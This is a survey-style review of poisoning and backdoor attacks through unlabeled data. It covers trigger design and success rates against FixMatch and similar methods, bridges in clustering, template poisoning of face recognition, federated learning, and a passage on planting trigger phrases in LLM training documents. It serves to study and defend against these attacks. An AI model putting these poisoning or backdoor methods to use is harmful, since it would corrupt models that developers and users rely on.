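Shejwalkar and colleagues report success rates above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations and between 49.8% and 57.1% in the other four. They write at one point that the rates exceed 80% in all cases, but elsewhere they mention two exceptions each for SVHN and STL-10. Even a 50% rate would be a serious problem for the victim, because an attacker whose first picture fails can try another.

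The paper doesn't explain why these four combinations were harder. Two of them use FlexMatch, but the attack worked well against FlexMatch on CIFAR-10, so the method alone can't be the reason.

A rate of 0.2% also represents a different share of the target class in each dataset. It amounts to 100 poisoned images on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is 2% of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 target class but 20% of the 500 in a CIFAR-100 one. This makes the high success rates on CIFAR-100 less surprising, and the share of the target class may be a better guide than the overall rate to how hard an attack is.

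Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points, and for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of this rise than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect, which is that the pattern gives the model an extra signal for learning the target class. Their explanation can't account for the rise, because accuracy on the target class rose by only 0.1 points. The class makes up a tenth of the test set, so this adds 0.01 points to the total.

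*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reproduced part of the result. The code for the repeating pattern was not available, so the paper rebuilt it from the published description. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt attack reached 93.8% against FixMatch and 90.1% against FlexMatch, slightly more than the original. These experiments used 4,000 labels instead of 100, so a large increase in labels didn't prevent the attack. The paper also reports 94.6% for FlexMatch on CIFAR-100, which the original study had left out.

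Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to improve the attack by adding copies of the poisoned images without raising the total amount of poison. This increased the success rate from 81.5% to 84.3% against UDA and from 87.9% to 89.1% against FlexMatch. The gain depended heavily on the number of copies, so they judged it wasn't worth the tuning. They also tried combining their pattern with the one from Narcissus, but that didn't work.

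### More poison and easier classes

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that adding too much poison lowered the attack's success rate. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.5% of all training data and got the best results between 0.2% and 0.4%. With very little poison, nearly all the poisoned images received the target class as their pseudo-label, but there were too few of them to teach the model the trigger. With a lot of poison, some images received pseudo-labels that were neither their true class nor the target class. The trigger then appeared with several labels, so it was a less reliable sign of the target class.

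Connor and Emanuele found no such decline. They tried poisoning rates from 0.08% to 5%, or 40 to 2,500 images, and success rose above 0.6% and then levelled off. The rates tested in the two studies barely overlap, because Shejwalkar and colleagues stopped at 0.5%, just below the point where Connor and Emanuele's attack starts to work. The studies also used different triggers, and Connor and Emanuele distorted their images. The decline may be specific to the repeating pattern rather than common to all backdoor attacks on unlabeled data. Feng and Li's success rate of 97.1% at 1% poison, with yet another trigger, also suggests this. A defender therefore can't count on an attack failing because the attacker added too much poison.

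The attack's success also depends on the target class. Some classes were harder to attack because the model recognised them poorly. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, these included "bird" and "cat", which the model classified correctly only 72% and 65% of the time. But the attack also succeeded only about 65% of the time for "frog" and "ship", which the model recognised well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the model can learn them without relying on the trigger.

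Connor and Emanuele found a similar pattern. When they distorted the poisoned images only slightly, the backdoor was weak for "automobile" and "ship" but very strong for several other classes. If a class is easy, the model is sure to assign the right pseudo-label, but it can do so without the trigger. Their main experiments address this trade-off.

### Why some of the poison should confuse the model

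Connor and Emanuele started with pictures of the target class and made them harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They either blended in a picture from another class or used adversarial perturbations that pushed the image away from its own class but not toward any particular other class. The victim trained with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels.

With no distortion, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time on average over five target classes, but results varied widely between them. Moderate perturbations raised the average to 93.6% and made the results much more consistent. Strong perturbations made the attack fail. Blends followed the same pattern, and the best average in the study was 96.9%.

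To find out why, Connor and Emanuele sorted the poisoned images during training into those the model confidently assigned to the target class, those it confidently assigned to another class, and those below the confidence threshold. With weak distortion, most of the images quickly received the target class. Their ordinary features were still clear, so learning the trigger would have helped the model little. With strong distortion, most received other labels, spread over many classes. This is like the example of a trigger on ten images from each class, where the trigger doesn't help predict the label.

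With moderate distortion, the model assigned many of the images to the target class and learned to associate that class with the trigger. Other images remained hard to classify, and the trigger was the most reliable feature the model could use for them. Connor and Emanuele conclude that the backdoor forms only if most of the poisoned images get the target label, and that it stays weak unless a smaller share are hard to classify.

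They tested this by mixing the two kinds of image in an attack on "automobile", one of the classes that had resisted weak distortion. Undistorted images alone worked poorly. Replacing some of them with heavily distorted ones made the attack more successful, but replacing too many made it fail. In another test, they started with 500 moderately distorted images. Replacing 25 of them with strongly distorted ones helped slightly and gave a reliable attack, but replacing 125 made it useless.

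Perturbations and blends distort images very differently, yet they had similar success rates whenever a fully trained network recognised a similar share of the distorted images. This supports the idea that the outcome depends on the pseudo-labels rather than on some special property of adversarial perturbations. It also makes the attack more practical, since calculating perturbations requires a network trained on plenty of labeled data and blending two pictures does not.

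The success rate stayed low for a long time and then jumped within a short stretch of training. At the same moment, the model began confidently assigning nearly all the poisoned images to the target class, including some it had confidently assigned to other classes before.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 300 of 500 poisoned images have the confident pseudo-label "dog", 50 have other confident labels, and 150 are below the confidence threshold. Training ignores the 150, so 300 of the 350 images in use (86%) connect the trigger with "dog". As the model begins to rely on the trigger, it becomes more confident that the 150 ignored images are dogs too. Once they all pass the threshold, the share is 450 out of 500 (90%). The trigger is now a stronger clue, so the model can change the remaining 50 labels to "dog" as well, which brings the share to 100%. Each corrected pseudo-label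 makes the next correction easier, as in the usual feedback loop of semi-supervised learning, but here the label spreads through a shared trigger instead of through a series of similar images.

The loop may be weaker in methods that don't assign each image a single label. In one comparison, with "airplane" as the target class, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against FixMatch and 59.5% against UDA, whose sharpened probabilities preserve some of the model's uncertainty about an image. But this comparison covers only one class, and Shejwalkar and colleagues succeeded 95.5% of the time against UDA on SVHN, so UDA is not a reliable defense.

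Connor and Emanuele also trained the model on the labeled images alone for 20,000 steps before adding the unlabeled ones. This lowered the success rate only slightly. Evidently, the model learns much less that can compete with the trigger from 250 labeled images than from pretraining on ImageNet.

### Triggers that are harder to see

Connor and Emanuele chose a conspicuous trigger because they wanted to study the worst case before considering concealment. The repeating pattern is much fainter, though Shejwalkar and colleagues consider visibility a minor issue because they assume that nobody inspects the unlabeled set. If the owner did inspect it, or used software to pick out suspicious images, the attacker would have to find a less visible trigger.

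Feng and Li designed one that differs from image to image. They train a second network, the generator, which takes a picture and produces a faint pattern to add to it. The generator learns with the help of a stand-in for the victim's model. Its main aim is to minimise

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\ell(y^t, F(x^t)) - \nabla_\theta\,\ell(y^t, F(x^b)) \big\rVert^2$$

Here F is the stand-in model and θ its weights, x^t is an ordinary image of the target class y^t, x^b is an image with the pattern, and ℓ is the loss. The gradient ∇ describes how a training step on an image would change the weights. A small difference means an image with the pattern would change the weights in almost the same way as an ordinary image of the target class. A second term in the full formula keeps the pattern faint.

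With 500 poisoned images, the success rate across six training methods was 87% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 29% to 80% on SVHN. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The attacker in these tests built the stand-in from the same dataset that the victim used, which makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. When Feng and Li used CIFAR-100 instead, with the target class added, the success rate for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 was still 94%.

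Carlini's attack on single inputs never succeeded against Mean Teacher, an older training method, but Feng and Li's backdoor reached 89% against it. Mean Teacher therefore seems to resist attacks in which labels have to spread along a series of blends, but not attacks whose poison belongs to the target class from the start.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from poisoning. The generator trains on images of all classes, so its pattern may push any picture toward the target class even in a model that wasn't trained on the poison, which would make the attack evasion rather than a backdoor. Testing the same pattern on an unpoisoned model would separate the two effects, but Feng and Li's main results don't include such a test. The attack's failure with poison from other classes doesn't rule out evasion, because training on those images could have taught the model to ignore the pattern.

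Other hidden triggers alter an image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Strengthening one adds a regular ripple to the entire image, so any crop made during augmentation still contains part of the trigger. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) uses this kind of trigger against models that learn from images without labels. Broader and stronger waves make the attack more effective but also easier to notice. The attacker can keep the ripple weak in the poisoned images, where someone might see it, and use a stronger one later to set off the backdoor.

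*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports that a frequency trigger also works in semi-supervised learning. It credits the trigger to another paper but links to the code for the attack on self-supervised learning. With 0.2% of all training data poisoned, the trigger succeeded 85% to 92% of the time against FixMatch on the four standard datasets, and 76% to 93% against FlexMatch. It did much better than the repeating pattern where that pattern had struggled, reaching 86% instead of 50% against FlexMatch on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, however, it reached 76% against FlexMatch, compared with 95% for the repeating pattern.

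They judge the frequency trigger the harder of the two to see and print 100 poisoned images of each kind as evidence, but they did not test this with human reviewers. Defenders can also look for a regular pattern. In *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-Supervised Learning*, Lee et al. (2025) clean the unlabeled images by altering selected frequencies.

Several newer attacks also use unlabeled images but target other kinds of training. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) attacks active learning, in which the model selects unlabeled images for people to label. The attacker again can't choose the labels, so each poisoned image has to show the target class and look normal enough for an annotator to label it correctly. *FIDA* (2026) attacks face-recognition models that learn without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) targets models that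 sort images into groups. These models train without any labeled images, so the attacker can't rely on the model having learned to recognize a class such as dogs.

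## The same weakness in other systems that learn without labels

The attacks described so far mostly work through the pseudo-labels of image classifiers. Some attacks on other kinds of systems are older, and a few targeted systems that had no pseudo-labels, labeled data or neural network. These attacks on other systems help separate the weaknesses of particular training methods from those of learning without labels in general.

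### Bridges between clusters

Clustering software groups examples by similarity alone. Security analysts use it to sort malicious programs into families, which helps them write detection rules and spot new kinds of attack. Many of these programs come from public services that accept files from anyone, including attackers.

Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, attacked a common method, single-linkage clustering:

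1. Every example starts as a cluster of its own.
2. The program merges the two closest clusters. It measures the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members.
3. It repeats this until all remaining clusters are farther apart than a chosen cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and the nearest members of two clusters are 1.0 apart, so the program keeps the clusters separate. If an attacker adds one example halfway between those two members, it lies 0.5 from each, and the program merges the two clusters. This happens no matter how many examples the clusters hold or how far apart most of them are. For a gap of 2.0, the attacker would need three examples, spaced 0.5 apart. Biggio and colleagues credit Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the idea of these bridges. Their own attack tries the midpoint of each of the shortest links between clusters, keeps the one that changes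 the result most, and then looks for the next.

In their experiments, the attacker knew all the data and the program's settings. But the researchers also helped the defender by resetting the program's cutoff after each added example to the value that came closest to restoring the original clusters. A real program couldn't do this, because that would require knowing what the clusters would have been without the attack.

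Under these conditions, the bridges mostly broke clusters up instead of joining them. Adding 25 examples to 475 malware samples raised the number of clusters from about 9 to between 20 and 25. With 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, adding about two images was enough to raise the number from 3 to 100, the most the program could choose. Almost all of the 100 clusters still contained images of only one digit. The number probably rose because the program can keep two bridged clusters apart only by lowering the cutoff to less than half the old gap between them, which also splits other clusters.

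Randomly generated examples did not change the existing malware or digit clusters, since each example became a new cluster. To merge existing clusters, the attacker has to know where to place the examples that bridge them.

Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, repeated the attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. Malheur represents each program by the kinds of action it performs, so the attacker can add a bridge only by making a working malicious program with a suitable set of actions. They started with one of the two programs to be connected and added actions from the other until the result was about equally far from both. They never removed an action, so the program could still do its original harm.

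On malware collected up to 2009, the attack reduced 40 clusters to 5 when the attacker supplied 2% of the samples, and to a single cluster at 5%. It worked less well on 657 programs from 2013, where some bridges ended up too far from both neighbours to connect them and the attack stalled before merging everything. It still did a lot of damage, since about 58% of all pairs went from sharing a cluster to not sharing one, or the reverse. That figure comes from the researchers' final score of 250. They describe it as 250 changed pairs among 329 programs, but by their formula the score is the square root of the number of changed pairs.

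These figures come from a simplified version of Malheur, with its shortcut for large collections switched off, and the attacker knew the data and the cutoff. An attacker who had to guess the cutoff could place the bridges closer together but would need more of them.

In another experiment in the 2013 study, the attacker tried to hide examples in an existing cluster. Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that the program would group them with the 6s. Moderate changes were enough, and the images still looked like 3s. With larger changes, some of the images separated from the 6s again. The researchers explain that a few half-altered images had connected the rest to the 6s, and moving those few closer to the 6s reopened the gap. Carlini's series of blended images failed similarly when he put too few images in one part of it.

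Bridges in clustering show that examples can pass on group membership without pseudo-labels, as long as the system treats near neighbours as belonging together. The attacker achieves less this way, because merging or shattering clusters is only an availability attack, while Carlini's attacker chose both the input and the wrong answer.

Biggio and colleagues suspected that methods based on averages would resist bridges better than one based only on the nearest members. They didn't test this, but later work on face recognition offers a comparison.

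### Face recognition that updates itself

A phone that unlocks by face recognition stores a template, a set of numbers computed from a few pictures of its owner. Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems update the template with new pictures whenever they accept someone as the owner.

This is self-training, one of the oldest forms of semi-supervised learning. The pictures taken at enrolment are the labeled set, and the pictures of everyone who later looks into the camera are the unlabeled data. The system's decision that a picture shows the owner is a pseudo-label, and the minimum similarity required for an update serves as a confidence threshold. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues made the same connection in 2012 in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. Unlike in FixMatch, the updates usually change only the template, not the network that turns pictures into numbers.

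In the system they studied, the template x_c is the average of n pictures, each in numerical form. A new picture x moves it to

$$x_c' = x_c + \frac{x - x_c}{n}$$

The attacker wants to move the template from the victim's face to the attacker's own. The fastest way is to present a series of fake faces on the straight line between the two, each as far from the current template as the system will tolerate. Let R be the distance between the two faces and d the largest distance at which the system still updates. If n stays fixed, every fake moves the template by d/n, and the attacker needs at least nR/d of them. If the system counts every picture it has ever accepted, n grows, each new fake has less influence, and the minimum is about

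$$n\,\big(e^{R/d}-1\big)$$

With n = 10 and R twice as large as d, these come to 20 and 64 fakes. A template that moves slowly under attack is more secure, but it also adapts slowly when its owner grows a beard.

Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim among 40 people. With n fixed at 10, the system accepted the attacker's real face about 1% of the time before the attack, 10% to 20% after five fakes, and nearly half the time after ten. By then it often rejected the victim, who would probably notice. The system was also weak before the attack, recognising some users less than half the time, and no genuine pictures of the victim arrived during the attack to correct the template.

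Two follow-ups relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the template. In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) gave the attacker only a similar photograph of the victim, such as one from a social network. The attack still worked in the one pair they show, but it took more fakes. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) report that the attack also worked against other matching methods and against systems that keep several templates for each person.

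### Coloured glasses and rejected attempts

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied an attacker who has to stand in front of a face-recognition system's camera. An attacker who could feed any picture into the system would not need to poison it, because a picture of the victim would unlock it. The attacker in the study has one photograph of the victim and wears glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame. A program calculates the pattern so that the network's numbers for the attacker's face move toward the victim's. The first pair of glasses makes the attacker resemble the victim closely enough for the system to accept the picture and add it to the template. The next pair can then disguise the attacker a little less. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses, while still accepting the victim.

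The study tested 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim with three modern networks. Each template started with ten pictures of the victim, and the system added every picture it accepted. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table shows the success rates when the attacker knew the network. Each range covers the three networks when the template gives old and new pictures equal weight.

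| How the system compares faces | After 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| One-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around them | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The nearest-picture rule was by far the easiest to poison. It resembles single-linkage clustering, where one well-placed example extends the group. Averaging slowed the attack, as Biggio and colleagues had suspected for clustering, but it didn't stop an attacker with ten attempts. When the system gave more weight to recent pictures, the lowest success rate after ten samples was 71%.

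In Carlini's attack, a poisoned image that never passes the confidence threshold is only wasted, but a picture rejected by a phone can end the attack. Apple's Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failed attempts, according to Lovisotto and colleagues. The attacker doesn't know the system's exact acceptance threshold, but can estimate it by rehearsing the attack on other people's pictures. With estimates based on only ten rehearsed pairs, the system accepted 79% to 83% of the samples the attacker chose to present, so getting ten samples accepted would take twelve or thirteen attempts.

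Attackers who didn't know the network did much worse. When they designed the glasses for one network and used them against another, the attack succeeded in about 15% of cases overall, and in 5% to 30% depending on the combination. For 85% of the pairs, the attack failed at the very start because no version of the glasses produced a picture that the system would accept. Only 2% failed because ten samples were too few. DeHiB's disguised images failed in a similar way in semi-supervised learning when the attacker lacked the victim's labeled set, since that poison also relied on fooling a model that the attacker didn't have.

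Even the 15% may be too high for a real attack. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so nobody had to print them, wear them or get the pose and lighting right. They also let the attacker practise on the target system, even in the tests where its network was supposed to be unknown. They did, however, penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and require each pattern to work across many pictures of the attacker.

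The system kept the victims' original pictures in the template, so it rejected victims hardly more often than before, and they would have had little reason to complain. In the 2012 experiment, where n was fixed, the attack gradually pushed the victim's pictures out of the template. A growing template therefore makes poisoning slower but also makes a successful attack harder to notice.

### A detector that looks at direction

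Lovisotto and colleagues also designed a detector. An attack has to pull the template toward one particular face, so its updates should all point the same way, while ordinary changes in pose and light should be more scattered. The detector takes the direction Δ from each new picture to the centre of the template and compares consecutive directions:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

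The result is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the result is too high, the system removes the new pictures from the template.

Some legitimate changes in appearance, such as growing a beard, also shift a person's pictures in a consistent direction. The researchers therefore tested the detector on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates that involved age, pose, facial hair or glasses. When they set the threshold so that the detector missed attacks as often as it raised false alarms, both rates were between 5% and 8%, depending on the network. For people who had put on glasses or sunglasses, the rates were 11% to 15%.

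At that setting, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks on the system that compares faces with the average. It did so by the second sample, when that system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. The detector needs two updates to compare, so it cannot flag an attack after the first. Under the nearest-picture rule, that first update alone let the attacker in 38% to 61% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector could also try a less direct route, which would take more samples and carry a higher risk of rejection, but Lovisotto and colleagues did not test one.

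### Data that stays on users' devices

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device trains a copy on its own examples and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. If users don't label their pictures, the shared model can supply pseudo-labels.

The server's owner can't review this data because the system is designed to keep it private. An attacker only needs to join with a phone, rather than get past a web crawler.

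Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*, simulated such a system with 100 devices and 10,000 labeled images on the server. Their main attack resembles Carlini's, but it inserts copies of images with random noise added instead of blends of two images. At a stated poison rate of 0.1% of the unlabeled data, it succeeded 58% of the time on CIFAR-10 when all the poison was on one device, and 75% when the same amount was spread over 30. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the rates were 66% and 84%. Spreading the poison probably helps because the server averages the devices' updates, so one device out of 100 has little influence. When each device held images of only two classes, as real users' collections might, the success rate with poison on 30 devices rose to 86% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST.

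The study is better evidence that the attack can work in a federated system than of how little poison it takes. Dividing the remaining 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among 100 devices gives each one 400, and 0.1% of 400 is less than one image, so it isn't clear how much poison the attack used. The paper also gives identical FixMatch results for two set-ups that it describes differently, one with a single compromised device and one with thirty.

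Someone who controls a device can do more than add images. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who changed the pseudo-labels on their devices or sent the server false weights, which goes beyond poisoning only the unlabeled data. With 1% poison, these attacks lowered the model's accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points. The researchers call their main attack much stronger, but they measured that attack by its success on chosen inputs and the others by lost accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures which is worse.

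As a defence, the server can compare each device's update with the one it computes from its own labeled data and discard those that point in a different direction. This lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 12% with 0.1% poison.

*Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) studies radio devices that together train a model to detect which frequencies are free. A selfish participant could teach the model that a channel is always busy and then have it to itself. The attackers in this study do so by changing labels, so it doesn't test poisoning through unlabeled data alone, but it is still relevant for two reasons. First, many defences assume that most participants are honest, yet even a minority of attackers can outnumber the honest devices in a single round of training, because the server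 picks only some devices each time. Second, the system corrects its pseudo-labels with a measurement of signal strength that doesn't depend on the model, whereas an image classifier trained with FixMatch has no such independent check. The measurement was only about 60% accurate when used alone in earlier work, but poison that misleads the model doesn't automatically distort the measurement too.

### Detectors of malware and intrusions

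Programs that detect malware, fraud or network intrusions have a similar problem, since some of the data they learn from comes from the people they are supposed to catch. Labels are scarce because an expert has to investigate each case. *SemiScope* (Shu, Xia and He, 2026) lists uses of semi-supervised learning for all three, as well as for insider threats, and recommends self-training. On four of five datasets, self-training with labels for only 20% to 30% of the examples scored within one point of a classifier trained with every label. The score balances performance on both classes.

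Such a detector seems open to a gradual attack. A malware author could release a series of programs, starting with one the detector confidently classifies as harmless and getting closer to the real malware with each version. If the detector accepts each one as harmless and retrains on it, the "harmless" label could spread along the series. Shu and colleagues mention that ambiguous examples often get the label of the more common class. This could help the attacker when most examples are harmless.

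But they study accuracy and tuning, and this attack is an inference from the experiments on faces and clusters. It may be harder than with images. Shu and colleagues point out that random distortions like those in FixMatch can be ambiguous for tables of program features, where changing one entry may change what the program does. The classifiers they recommend are also built from decision trees, which divide examples at sharp boundaries, so a small step between two versions can change the answer abruptly. The attacker would have to keep each new version on the right side of every boundary that affects the answer.

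### Pretraining without pseudo-labels

Many developers now use unlabeled data differently. They first train a network, called an encoder, to turn images into useful lists of numbers, or representations. This stage is called self-supervised learning, and it uses no labels or guessed classes. They then train a small classifier on the representations with a few labeled examples.

In a common version, contrastive learning, the program cuts two random crops from each image and trains the encoder to give them similar representations, while pushing the representations of different images apart. This assumes that two crops of one picture show the same thing. An attacker can violate that assumption with a picture that has a truck on the left and a bird on the right. One crop may contain only the truck and the other only the bird, and the encoder then learns to represent them alike. PoisonedEncoder,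 a 2022 attack, uses such composite pictures.

The developer later labels some birds and trains the classifier. Every label is correct, but the truck's representation already lies among those of the birds, so the classifier identifies it as a bird. There is no feedback loop like FixMatch's, so the attacker has to supply the false connection directly. The attacker must also guess that the developer will want to recognise birds, because an encoder can serve many different tasks.

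Backdoor attacks similarly shift from labels to representations. *HPE* (2026) explains that attackers can't use label-based methods on encoders trained without labels, so they link the trigger to the target in the representation itself. In its own attack on federated self-supervised learning, the attacker controls some of the devices and evades existing defences by keeping their updates close to the shared model. This attacker has more power than one who can only upload pictures.

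Carlini and Terzis attacked models that learn from pairs of images and captions. Nobody has to sort this data into classes, but the model learns what a picture shows from its caption, so a poisoned pair works much like a mislabeled example. An attacker who controls both the image and the caption doesn't have to steer the model's guesses.

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, so each document supplies its own labels even though no person annotated it. An attacker who plants a document can write both a trigger phrase and the words the model should produce after it. This is more like poisoning a labeled dataset than like Carlini's attack on an image classifier, in which the attacker supplies only images and the model has to infer the wrong label.

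The amount of poison needed may also follow a different rule in large language models. A 2025 paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues, cited in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), gives its result in its title: *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. If, for example, 1,000 documents were enough, they would make up 0.1% of a collection of a million and 0.0001% of a collection of a billion. In Carlini's experiments on image classifiers, by contrast, the poison rate seemed to matter more than the number of poisoned images.

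The difference may come from how often a model trains on each example. FixMatch runs for a fixed number of steps, so it uses each unlabeled image about 9,000 times on CIFAR-10 but only about 740 times on SVHN, which is larger. Developers of language models usually train for longer when they add text, and the model trains on most documents only once or a few times. Adding clean text then lowers the share of poisoned documents, but the model still trains on all the poisoned ones.

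## Labeled and unlabeled poisoning compared

To find out whether a poisoned image does more harm without a label than with one, researchers need to train on the same poison both ways and keep everything else the same. Connor and Emanuele came close to this with backdoor attacks, as did Shejwalkar and colleagues. Carlini instead compared his targeted attack with published attacks on labeled data, which differ from his in much more than the labels.

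### Carlini's tenfold difference

Carlini compares his own poison rate of 0.1% with a rate of 1%, which probably comes from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019). Zhu, Huang and colleagues made networks classify a chosen photograph of a frog as a ship. Their victim starts with a network trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and fine-tunes it on 500 labeled ones, five of which are poisoned.

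The labeled attack poisons 5 of 500 images, or 1%, while Carlini's unlabeled attack poisons 50 of 50,000, or 0.1%. The unlabeled attack therefore uses ten times as many poisoned images at a tenth of the rate. If the first 48,000 images also count as training data, the labeled attack's rate drops to about 0.01%, a tenth of Carlini's.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) reports success rates of up to 60% for another clean-label attack, which used 50 poisoned images against a victim that retrains the whole network. Carlini's success rates with 50 images were similar or higher. His attacker knew one of the victim's labeled images, while the attacker in the earlier work knew the model's weights.

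The labeled and unlabeled attacks also have different problems to solve. Zhu and colleagues' poison has to look like a ship to the person who labels it, so they changed five ship photographs only slightly. They chose the changes so that the frog's representation φ(x_t), the list of numbers the network computes from the photograph, is close to a weighted average of the ships' representations:

$$\phi(x_t)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1$$

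The last layer of the network is a linear classifier. If it scores all five ships higher for "ship" than for "frog", it must do the same for any weighted average of their representations. If the frog's representation exactly matches such an average, the network classifies the frog as a ship. The attack is harder if the victim also retrains the earlier layers, because this changes the representations. The basic version almost never worked in that case, and Zhu and colleagues had to match the representations at several layers.

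The frog photograph is not in the victim's training data, and adding it would work against the attacker because a person would label it "frog". Carlini's attacker can add the chosen photograph to the unlabeled set, where the model may eventually train on it with the wrong label. This advantage of unlabeled data may explain why simple blends are enough.

Carlini has shown the tenfold advantage only for his basic attack, which is conspicuous, because his variants with natural-looking images or without a known labeled image used up to 1% poison.

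An attacker who can write labels needs far less poison than either, since one mislabeled copy of the chosen photograph can be enough.

### The same poison with and without labels

The table compares these targeted attacks with the backdoor experiments. A dash means that the study did not report that test.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Labels | Labels and strong augmentation | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
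| Targeted, Zhu and colleagues | 5 (1% of the fine-tuning set) | over 50% | – | – |
| Targeted, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* | 50 | up to 60% | – | – |
| Targeted, Carlini | 50 (0.1% of the unlabeled set) | – | – | 7 of 8 |
| Backdoor, Connor and Emanuele, no distortion | 500 (1% of all data) | – | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, moderate distortion | 500 (1%) | – | 82.6% | 93.6% |
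| The same, strong distortion | 500 (1%) | – | above 82.6% | fails |
| Backdoor, Shejwalkar and colleagues, repeating pattern | 100 (0.2% of all data) | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Backdoor, Narcissus | 100 (0.2%) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Backdoor, clean-label BadNets | 2,500 (5%) with labels, 100 (0.2%) without | 83.4% | 0% | 10.1% |

Connor and Emanuele tested the same kind of poison on a supervised model, which had labels for all 50,000 images, and on FixMatch, which had labels for 250. Both models used the same network design and strong augmentation, and the results were averaged over five target classes. With moderate distortion, the attack's success rate was 11 percentage points higher on FixMatch than on the supervised model. With no distortion, it was more than twice as high.

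They call the second result surprising. Perhaps the supervised model relies little on the trigger because it has labels for thousands of clean images of the target class and quickly learns what the class looks like. FixMatch starts with only 25 labeled images of the class, so the trigger may help it more. If so, the poison does more harm because the rest of the data lacks labels, and it matters less whether the poisoned images have them. When Connor and Emanuele varied the number of labels, the attack still worked with 40,000, but this doesn't test the explanation because they used moderately distorted poison and ran each setting once.

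FixMatch's longer training may also have contributed. The supervised model trained for 100 passes through the data. FixMatch trained for 100,000 steps with 448 unlabeled images each, or about 900 passes through 50,000 images. It therefore processed each poisoned image about nine times as often, although it learned from the image only when its prediction passed the confidence threshold.

Results without distortion also varied so widely between target classes that five classes are too few to estimate the average precisely.

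When the labels are fixed, the attack keeps improving as the distortion gets stronger, because the model relies more on the trigger when a picture is harder to recognise. Without labels, strong distortion makes the attack fail, because most of the distorted pictures no longer get the target class as their pseudo-label.

This advantage for labeled poison depends on the labeler always assigning the label the attacker wants. In the most heavily blended images, 60% of the image comes from another class, but the supervised model still receives the target class as the label. A human labeler might choose the other class or reject the image. In practice, strong distortion could therefore make the labeled attack fail too, unless the attacker writes the labels.

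### What augmentation explains

FixMatch trains on unlabeled data and also uses strong augmentation, so it differs from an ordinary supervised model in two ways. Connor and Emanuele note that most backdoor research has tested attacks without augmentation. An attack that succeeds in those tests but fails against FixMatch may have failed because of the augmentation rather than the missing labels.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 help separate the two. They tested three attacks on a supervised model, on a supervised model with strong augmentation, and on FixMatch:

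- The repeating pattern lost 11 points when they added strong augmentation, and less than one more under FixMatch.
- Clean-label BadNets fell from 83.4% to zero when they added strong augmentation, even though every poisoned image still had its label and there were 2,500 of them.
- Narcissus lost only half a point to strong augmentation but failed completely under FixMatch.

Augmentation accounts for nearly all of the difference between ordinary supervised training and FixMatch on the first two attacks. A supervised model trained with strong augmentation would have resisted the BadNets poison just as well. Semi-supervised learning seems resistant to this attack because it almost always uses strong augmentation.

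Narcissus is the exception, because its faint pattern survived strong augmentation when the poisoned images had labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that it fails under FixMatch because the poisoned images don't get the target class as their pseudo-label. If so, the missing labels are the main cause, and augmentation contributes by making the pseudo-labels less reliable. FixMatch also had only 100 labels for the whole dataset, so the experiment can't show whether Narcissus failed because its own images lacked labels or because nearly all the others did.

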